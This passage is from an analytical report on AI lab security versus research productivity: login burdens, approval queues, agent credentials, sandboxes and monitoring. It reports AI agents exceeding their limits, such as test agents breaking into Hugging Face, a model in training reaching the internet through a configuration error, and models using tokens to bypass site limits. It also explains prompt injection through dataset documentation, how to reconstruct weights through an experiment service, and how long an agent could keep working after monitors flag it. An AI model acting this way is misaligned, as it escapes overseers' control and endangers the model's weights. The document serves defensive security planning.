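Failed logins are a bigger nuisance. More than one attempt in 20 failed or ended early. Most people recovered in about a minute, but a fifth of users typically did not log in successfully again until hours or days later. Some of them may have had nothing urgent to do. An administrator whose key breaks during an outage can't wait that long, so she needs a registered spare. Users at Illinois also raised 6,721 support tickets, about one for every 12 users, and enrollment was the most common cause.

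Supercomputer users were less happy about the change than these numbers might suggest. In September 2018, NERSC (2018) was the only major center in its Department of Energy program that didn't require a second factor, and it acknowledged that the existing access was "extremely convenient and productive". It made the second factor mandatory for most users early the next year, in the middle of its annual survey. NERSC's *2018 User Survey Results* records a small but statistically significant fall in overall satisfaction, from 6.38 to 6.22 out of 7. Users commonly complained about the new login, but also about storage limits and long waits for computing time, and NERSC doesn't know how much each contributed to the fall. One user called the second factor a pain, but "not so much of a pain that it hurts my work".

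Only about 8% of active users (577 people) answered, and anyone who had given up on NERSC probably didn't. The center's staff still considered the rollout a success. In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, they report that the harder problems were "largely social rather than technical" and say their temporary-key service reduced the burden on users and staff.

Users also lose time when weak logins let attackers in. Several European supercomputers closed for weeks after the May 2020 attacks, according to *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020). One eight-hour day lost to such a closure equals the time a user would spend on second factors in 21 years at the Illinois rate.

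### Jobs with nobody there to touch a key

A second login factor usually requires a person to be present, but ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's particle collider, send jobs to supercomputers automatically, at all hours. According to *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), some centers accommodate them by accepting connections only from a short list of network addresses and treating the address as the second factor, alongside a cryptographic key.

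This works, but a thief who takes over the listed server gets both the address and the key. A training cluster has similar jobs, such as nightly tests of the latest checkpoint. The company can reduce the risk by letting each key start only one specific job and blocking that job from sending checkpoints anywhere else.

It also matters whether a company helps affected users before it applies the rule to them. The University of Manitoba's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) on Grex* asks people who rely on unattended connections not to enroll until staff have helped them find a solution. People who enroll first might discover the problem only when an overnight job fails, and then look for their own way around the login.

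### A fault at three in the morning

A 40-hour work week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so about three quarters of random hardware faults will occur when most staff are at home. NIST's warning about daily or hourly failures is therefore a serious argument for fast remote access.

Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that a training run on about 16,000 accelerators stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per accelerator, a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop about every half hour.

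Software handled nearly all of Meta's stops, and only three in 54 days needed significant manual intervention. If each of those three had required an hour's drive to a secured room, the driving would have taken three hours, about 0.2% of the time. If every stop had instead needed a 15-minute approval before anyone could act, the cluster would have stood idle for almost two hours a day, or 8% of the time.

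A company with good automatic recovery can restrict its administrators much more than one would expect from the failure rate, because the scheduler moves the job to a spare machine and someone repairs the broken one in the morning. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, which saves more time by having the surviving machines recompute only the part of a training step that the failed machine lost, instead of going back to the last checkpoint.

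Recovery software needs standing permission to stop and restart machines, which a thief could misuse. It doesn't need permission to read the model weights or change the training program, so the company should withhold both.

Some faults still need a person quickly. If the shared storage or the scheduler fails, there may be nowhere to move the job. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, 16,000 idle accelerators cost $32,000 an hour, enough to pay for a well-staffed night shift. A fault in the training program can take longer to fix, because the researcher may have to run several diagnostics before she understands it. If each result takes ten minutes to get on an open cluster but half a day from an enclave, six diagnostics that would take an hour on the open cluster take three days in the enclave.

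### Four hundred requests a day

The sixty administrators in the earlier example made about ten requests a day. A company that also required researchers to request access might receive 400. If each takes 15 minutes to approve, people wait a total of:

400 × 15 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 person-hours a day

That is more time than 12 people work in a day. If written policy grants 95% of the requests immediately, the remaining 20 take 20 × 15 = 300 minutes, or five person-hours. At three minutes per decision, the approvers' daily work also falls from 20 hours to one.

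These figures treat waiting as lost time. Some people will do other work while they wait, but others will lose their train of thought and take longer than 15 minutes to recover it.

The average also doesn't show the worst delays. If two of the 20 requests arrive at night and each waits four hours for someone to wake up, the total daily wait rises from five hours to 12.5. Finding an approver for those two would save more time than speeding up the other 18.

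Automatic approval carries a risk, because nobody reads the 380 requests that the policy grants. A thief with a researcher's account will try to make only requests that are approved automatically. A person should therefore decide every request to copy a checkpoint, even if researchers make fifty a day. That many requests would be a reason to find out why so many people need the file.

### When people stop following the rule

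Studies of hospitals give some idea of what people do when security gets in the way of urgent work. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) describe clinicians who put foam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they stepped away from a computer. In some teams, the most junior member had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the sessions open.

The study explains why people get around rules, but it doesn't measure how often they do. AI researchers also face less urgent decisions than doctors, though they are much better at writing software that gets around a rule. A company can look for signs of this in its own records, such as one account logged in from two places or a sudden rise in copying just before permissions expire. It will learn more if people can report a bad rule without admitting they broke it.

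### Ways to give the time back

Each of the following designs saves time by giving up some protection.

| Design | What it saves | Risk it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved roles | Waiting for routine requests | A stolen account gets the same requests granted, with no human check |
| A service that runs experiments on the weights | Most requests to read the weights | Results can carry pieces of the weights |
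| Small, unprotected models for development | Approvals while researchers write and test code | Research ideas sit in a less protected place |
| Pairs of approvers on call | Long waits at night | Tired people approve requests, and a thief may learn who they are |
| Rehearsed break-glass access | Hours of confusion in an outage | More people know how to get around normal approval |

The second design probably helps researchers who study models the most. A researcher might submit an experiment that runs 10,000 prompts, changes the numbers inside the model at one layer, and reports how the answers differ. She would get a table of the results without receiving the model file.

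If the service is too generous, though, she can reconstruct the file from the results. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W:

y = Wx

If she can choose x and read y exactly, she can set the first number in x to one and the rest to zero, and y will be the first column of W. Repeating this for each position in x gives her all of W. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs takes 10,000 queries, which is a small experiment by research standards.

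She still has to take out about as much data as the weights contain. If the service limits her to 1 GB of results a day, a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days, or 500 if she rounds the weights to four bits. Like any cap on outgoing data, the limit has to cover all users together, because a hundred such allowances would add up to the full file in 20 days. The service should also return averages instead of raw numbers wherever the experiment allows.

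Small models help earlier in the work. A model with a billion parameters takes up only 2 GB, so a researcher can debug her program on an ordinary machine and submit it to the protected cluster once it works. Thiergart and colleagues similarly let researchers run experimental code before it passes full human review, as long as it stays inside the closed SL5 Network and outside the Weight Enclaves. But small models don't always behave like large ones, so some faults will appear only on the protected cluster. The code may also reveal a valuable training method, even if the small model is worthless.

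For urgent decisions, a company with 12 qualified approvers could put two on call each week, so each person is on call one week in six. The federal control on dual authorization, which the SL5 draft adopts, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. A company could reduce that risk by letting one person stop a job or disconnect a machine, while requiring two to restart it or open the weights.

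Frequent drills of the emergency route can lead security staff to ignore its alarm, so they should respond to every drill as if it were real. RAND describes a security level for the most protected research ideas at which operational rules have no exceptions, even when systems are down. A company at that level would have to accept idle hours during outages or keep enough authorized people on site.

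### Safety researchers and outside evaluators

A slow approval may delay a product team by a few days. But if it stops a safety researcher from finding a model's dangerous ability before release, any resulting harm falls on people outside the company. The company could reserve engineers to extend the experiment service with the methods safety researchers need. It could also set a deadline for deciding on unusual requests so that they don't wait behind commercial work.

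Outside evaluators have a harder time, since many can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such testing misses problems evaluators could find by studying a model's internal workings or retraining it. They also proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to keep this deeper access from leaking secrets.

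An approval system can also compromise an evaluator's independence. If she has to explain each experiment to an employee, the company learns what she is looking for and can refuse tests it doesn't want run. Under the SL5 draft, she would probably need a custodian beside her all day, and the company would log what she did. If she has ten working days before a release and getting access takes four of them, she also loses 40% of her testing time.

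The security team also has reasonable concerns about giving an outside evaluator access. A small evaluation group may work with several competing developers, and its laptops may be much easier to break into than the developers' own. A stolen model would also do the kind of harm evaluators want to prevent, since a thief could remove its safeguards.

Most of this conflict is about copying the weights, which evaluators rarely need to do. A company could let evaluators work on its own machines, where they could retrain a copy of the model but not take it out. Security staff could check the evaluators' tests for attempts to extract data, without showing the tests to the team that built the model. Attestation could help confirm that the model being tested is the one the company plans to release. If the company refuses a test, it should give written reasons that the evaluator may publish, with sensitive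 details removed.

This arrangement brings back some risk, because an evaluator allowed to retrain a model can produce a more dangerous version of it. The company should delete that version when the tests end and apply the same limit on outgoing data to the results.

### Colleagues who can no longer talk

Compartments protect ideas by preventing researchers in different compartments from discussing their work. A group of 200 researchers has 19,900 possible pairs. If the company divides them into four compartments of 50, only 4,900 pairs, about a quarter, can discuss their work freely. Most of the separated pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would.

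Lower levels of protection are much less restrictive to work under. RAND expects the first two of its levels for protecting research ideas to be a minimal burden and the third to impose noticeable constraints. The fourth bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. An AI developer can host its own assistant on the protected network, but its staff couldn't use a competitor's, even if it were better. These assessments rest on expert judgment, not on comparisons of research output before and after a change.

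The harm to hiring is even harder to see, because the company never meets the people who don't apply. Researchers may turn down a job that requires them to live near a secured office, report their foreign contacts or give notice of travel. The company could apply these rules only to people who handle the most sensitive work, and let others contribute through the experiment service or on small models. It would then have to make sure this second group could still build good careers, or the best researchers would avoid it.

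### The developer that moves first

Stricter security costs a company research time immediately, as OpenAI reported in 2026, while a rival with looser rules may release a better model sooner. For a company that cares only about its lead, a restriction is worth having if:

p × L > c

Here p is the amount by which the restriction lowers the yearly chance of theft, L is the weeks of lead a theft would destroy, and c is the weeks of research lost to the restriction each year. A rule that slows all research by 5% takes 2.6 weeks a year. If a theft would destroy a 26-week lead, the rule has to lower the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. A second login factor takes so little time at the Illinois rate that it would only have to lower the chance by one in 2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

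Nobody knows p precisely, and a company under pressure can easily persuade itself that p is small. The formula also leaves out the harm a stolen model might do to everyone else. A rule that slows research by 5% could therefore benefit the public even if it leaves the company worse off.

Common rules would remove part of this problem. If every leading developer lost 2.6 weeks a year, their relative positions would barely change. But foreign competitors might not follow the rules, and the burden would be heavier for small companies. Keeping two approvers on call is easy for a company with thousands of employees, but it takes a tenth of the staff at a company of twenty. A small company that can't afford to protect a powerful model may have to rent a secured cluster and trust its operator with the model's weights.

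## What access to give AI agents that run experiments

A company that receives 400 access requests a day can still have people decide the sensitive ones, but AI agents make far more requests. They start training jobs, edit code and use credentials around the clock, and one researcher can launch fifty of them in a morning. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 32 million a day. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take about 11,200 people working eight hours a day.

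According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic instead uses software to screen every action before an agent carries it out. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the software missed, or how many of the blocked ones were false alarms, which usually outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. A company therefore has to rely mainly on limiting in advance what the agents' credentials allow.

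### An agent with a researcher's rights

The easiest way to give an agent access is to run it under the account of the person who launched it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to try twenty learning rates on a small model overnight to find the best one. (The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the weights.)

| What her account allows | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Read the datasets of three projects | Read one dataset |
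| Submit jobs on up to 4,000 accelerators | Submit jobs on 64 accelerators until morning |
| Change the team's shared training code | Change a private copy |
| Read checkpoints of the frontier model | Nothing |
| Download software from the internet | Use packages the company has already approved |
| Read her email and the team's messages | Nothing |

A researcher's account has the permissions for every task in her job, but under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only those it needs for its current task. If the agent uses her account and makes a mistake, it could overwrite code that the whole team depends on.

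An attacker could also take control of the agent, for example by planting an instruction in the dataset's documentation, which the agent reads before it starts. Guo and Tomlinson call this prompt injection and consider language models particularly vulnerable to it because they usually have to handle material from untrusted sources. An agent that followed the instruction could send a checkpoint anywhere the researcher could. With only the access in the right-hand column, it could spoil a night's results and misuse one dataset.

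An agent, like the other insiders in the NIST draft, may do harm with credentials that the company gave it, so stronger logins don't help prevent this.

### Identities and credentials for agents

An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the person who launched it. When the agent starts, the identity service would record who launched it, for what task and until when. The service should then grant only permissions that the task allows and the person also holds. If it didn't check the person's permissions, a junior researcher could get an agent to read a file that she isn't allowed to open, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. If the agent launches helpers, none should get permissions that the agent lacks.

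Frequent renewal doesn't inconvenience an agent, so its credentials can expire much sooner than an administrator's, which last two hours. A ten-minute credential could renew automatically while the task stays open. Short credentials matter more as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. A credential that covered a whole task of that length would stay valid all night, while nobody was watching. The company should also issue credentials when a job starts running rather than when it is submitted, because the job may wait in the scheduler's queue for hours.

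If 30,000 agents each renewed one credential every ten minutes, the service would issue 4.3 million a day. People can't approve each one, but they can approve types of task. Someone would decide once that a search for a learning rate may use one dataset and 64 accelerators, and the service would apply that decision to every such search. Closing a task would end the agent's access within ten minutes.

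An even safer option is to never give the agent the key. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets this rule for cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. The evaluations run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model, and the keys stay outside. A company could do the same for research agents by placing a relay outside the sandbox to check each request against the task, attach the key and pass the request on. An agent could still misuse the service while its task was open, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

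Anthropic has since found a practical reason for such a rule. An agent that can see an access token may use it for something the token's owner never intended. In some internal runs, Anthropic's models used tokens to retrieve information that websites charge for, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

### Who answers for an agent

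If each agent has a separate identity, investigators can tell which one did something. But a company can't discipline an agent, so each one also needs a named person who can stop it and must explain what it did. One person can't read everything five hundred agents do, so the company should limit how many agents a person may run, or give large groups of agents only permissions they can't do much damage with.

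An agent's code is the hardest thing to supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. An agent that can change a program has, in effect, the permissions of whatever runs that program. For example, an agent with no access to the job scheduler itself still controls the scheduler if it can edit the scheduler's configuration files without review.

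A company can let agents propose any change but restrict who may accept it. Anthropic uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Automated review can keep up with the volume of changes, but the rules that govern access change rarely enough that two people could approve every edit to them.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume.

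OpenAI described its new rules on 18 August. Stronger sandboxes are now required for any workload that runs model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output, which might include a program that grades an agent's answers. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet or to another internal network. The strictest rules apply to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks.

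Continuous monitoring supports these limits. OpenAI requires it whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an alert is in the most serious category, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system flags a concern, which is long enough to copy a large model over a fast connection, so the sandbox and network limits have to hold without help from staff.

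OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers (running models, not training them), so every 100 accelerators running monitored agents would need about 20 more for the monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of an advanced cluster, which is an overstatement because a cluster also does work that isn't monitored this way.

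The delay may have hurt OpenAI more than the spending on computing did. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. When it published the post, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet the new standard. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which shortened the delay for the researchers with the strongest case for access.

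### Training without the internet

The August rules didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the rest of the month.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without internet access. Agents still get browsers and places to run code, but they browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, and only authorized agents may communicate. OpenAI announced the change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It intends to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve, but hasn't said what improvement would be enough.

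After July, OpenAI still allowed a few outside connections for performance metrics, logging and authentication. Its own tests then found that almost every one of these services had flaws that gave agents some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since applied patches and tightened the network further. A company should therefore treat every support service as part of the agents' network, whether or not the agents have permission to use it. Metrics can be sent out over a one-way link. Authentication requires a reply, so it is safer to put a separate identity service inside the isolated area.

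Isolation takes a lot of work to maintain. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained in September that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that cutting whole data centers off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted this would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. OpenAI's change is narrower because it removes the models' internet access without settling how researchers connect. Stored pages can also replace much of what an agent would look up, but they don't help with tasks that need current data.

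Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort earlier, in April, and later assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the end of August, it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so an engineer has to allow a destination before an agent's code can reach it. Internal services also verify each other's identity before they communicate.

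In October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This restriction doesn't cover ordinary internal use, although *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the problems that prompted it had occurred there too. *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents to centralized infrastructure with robust isolation. This should also help limit agents' use of researchers' access rights, since an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop can often use the passwords and open sessions it finds there.

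### Experiments outside the Weight Enclaves

An agent's model and the commands it issues can run on different machines. The accelerators that hold the weights generate the next command as a short piece of text. A second machine with no copy of the weights runs the command and sends back the result.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft relies on this separation. A protected model runs inside a Weight Enclave, while the experiments it writes run elsewhere on the closed SL5 Network, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Like researchers' experimental code, these experiments can start before full human review. OpenAI's announcements focus on keeping agents' code off the internet, while the SL5 draft also keeps that code away from the weights. A compromised experiment would then be unable to read the weights and would have no outside connection for sending them out.

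The arrangement works less well for a very large number of agents, because all their commands have to leave the enclave. If 30,000 agents each send out 50 tokens a second, at 32 bits per token, the total is:

30,000 × 50 × 32 = 48 million bits per second

With a limit of 48 Mbit/s, a thief who used all of it could take a 2 TB model out of the enclave in less than four days, although he would still be on the closed network. If the model's reasoning stays in the enclave and only a tenth of the tokens leave as commands, the limit can fall to 4.8 Mbit/s and the theft would take 39 days.

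Some experiments, such as studies of the model's internal workings, need the protected weights. Their code has to go through testing and signing, so an agent that can write a new version every minute will spend most of its time waiting. An experiment outside the enclave could also train a new model powerful enough to need protection. The company may not find out in time unless it limits how much computing a single experiment can use.

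Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect many defenses against foreign states to also work against such models, and leave measures specific to this threat for later versions.

### Whether agents could replace human access

Agents can work under limits that few employees would accept. A company can record everything they do without invading anyone's privacy and can erase their machine after each task. Some research also needs very little access. Anthropic describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. An agent could do that work without an internet connection or access to the company's weights.

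Agents could also take over some work that now requires people with privileged access. If an agent could diagnose a failed node using a short list of permitted commands, an administrator working from home wouldn't need root access to do it. A researcher could receive an agent's conclusions about a model's internal data without being able to copy the data. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

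Replacing human access with agent access only helps if the agents' access is narrower than the access it replaces. An agent that repairs any fault on any machine needs roughly an administrator's powers. For routine restarts, a fixed script is safer because text planted by an attacker can't change what it does. The people who run the agent platform would also become very attractive targets, since one of their accounts might control thousands of agents.

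If thirty thousand agents all run the same model, a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on many others. Two-party authorization only works if the second party might refuse, so a company shouldn't count one agent's approval of another agent's request as independent when both run the same model. At least one person should have to approve any request to copy weights.
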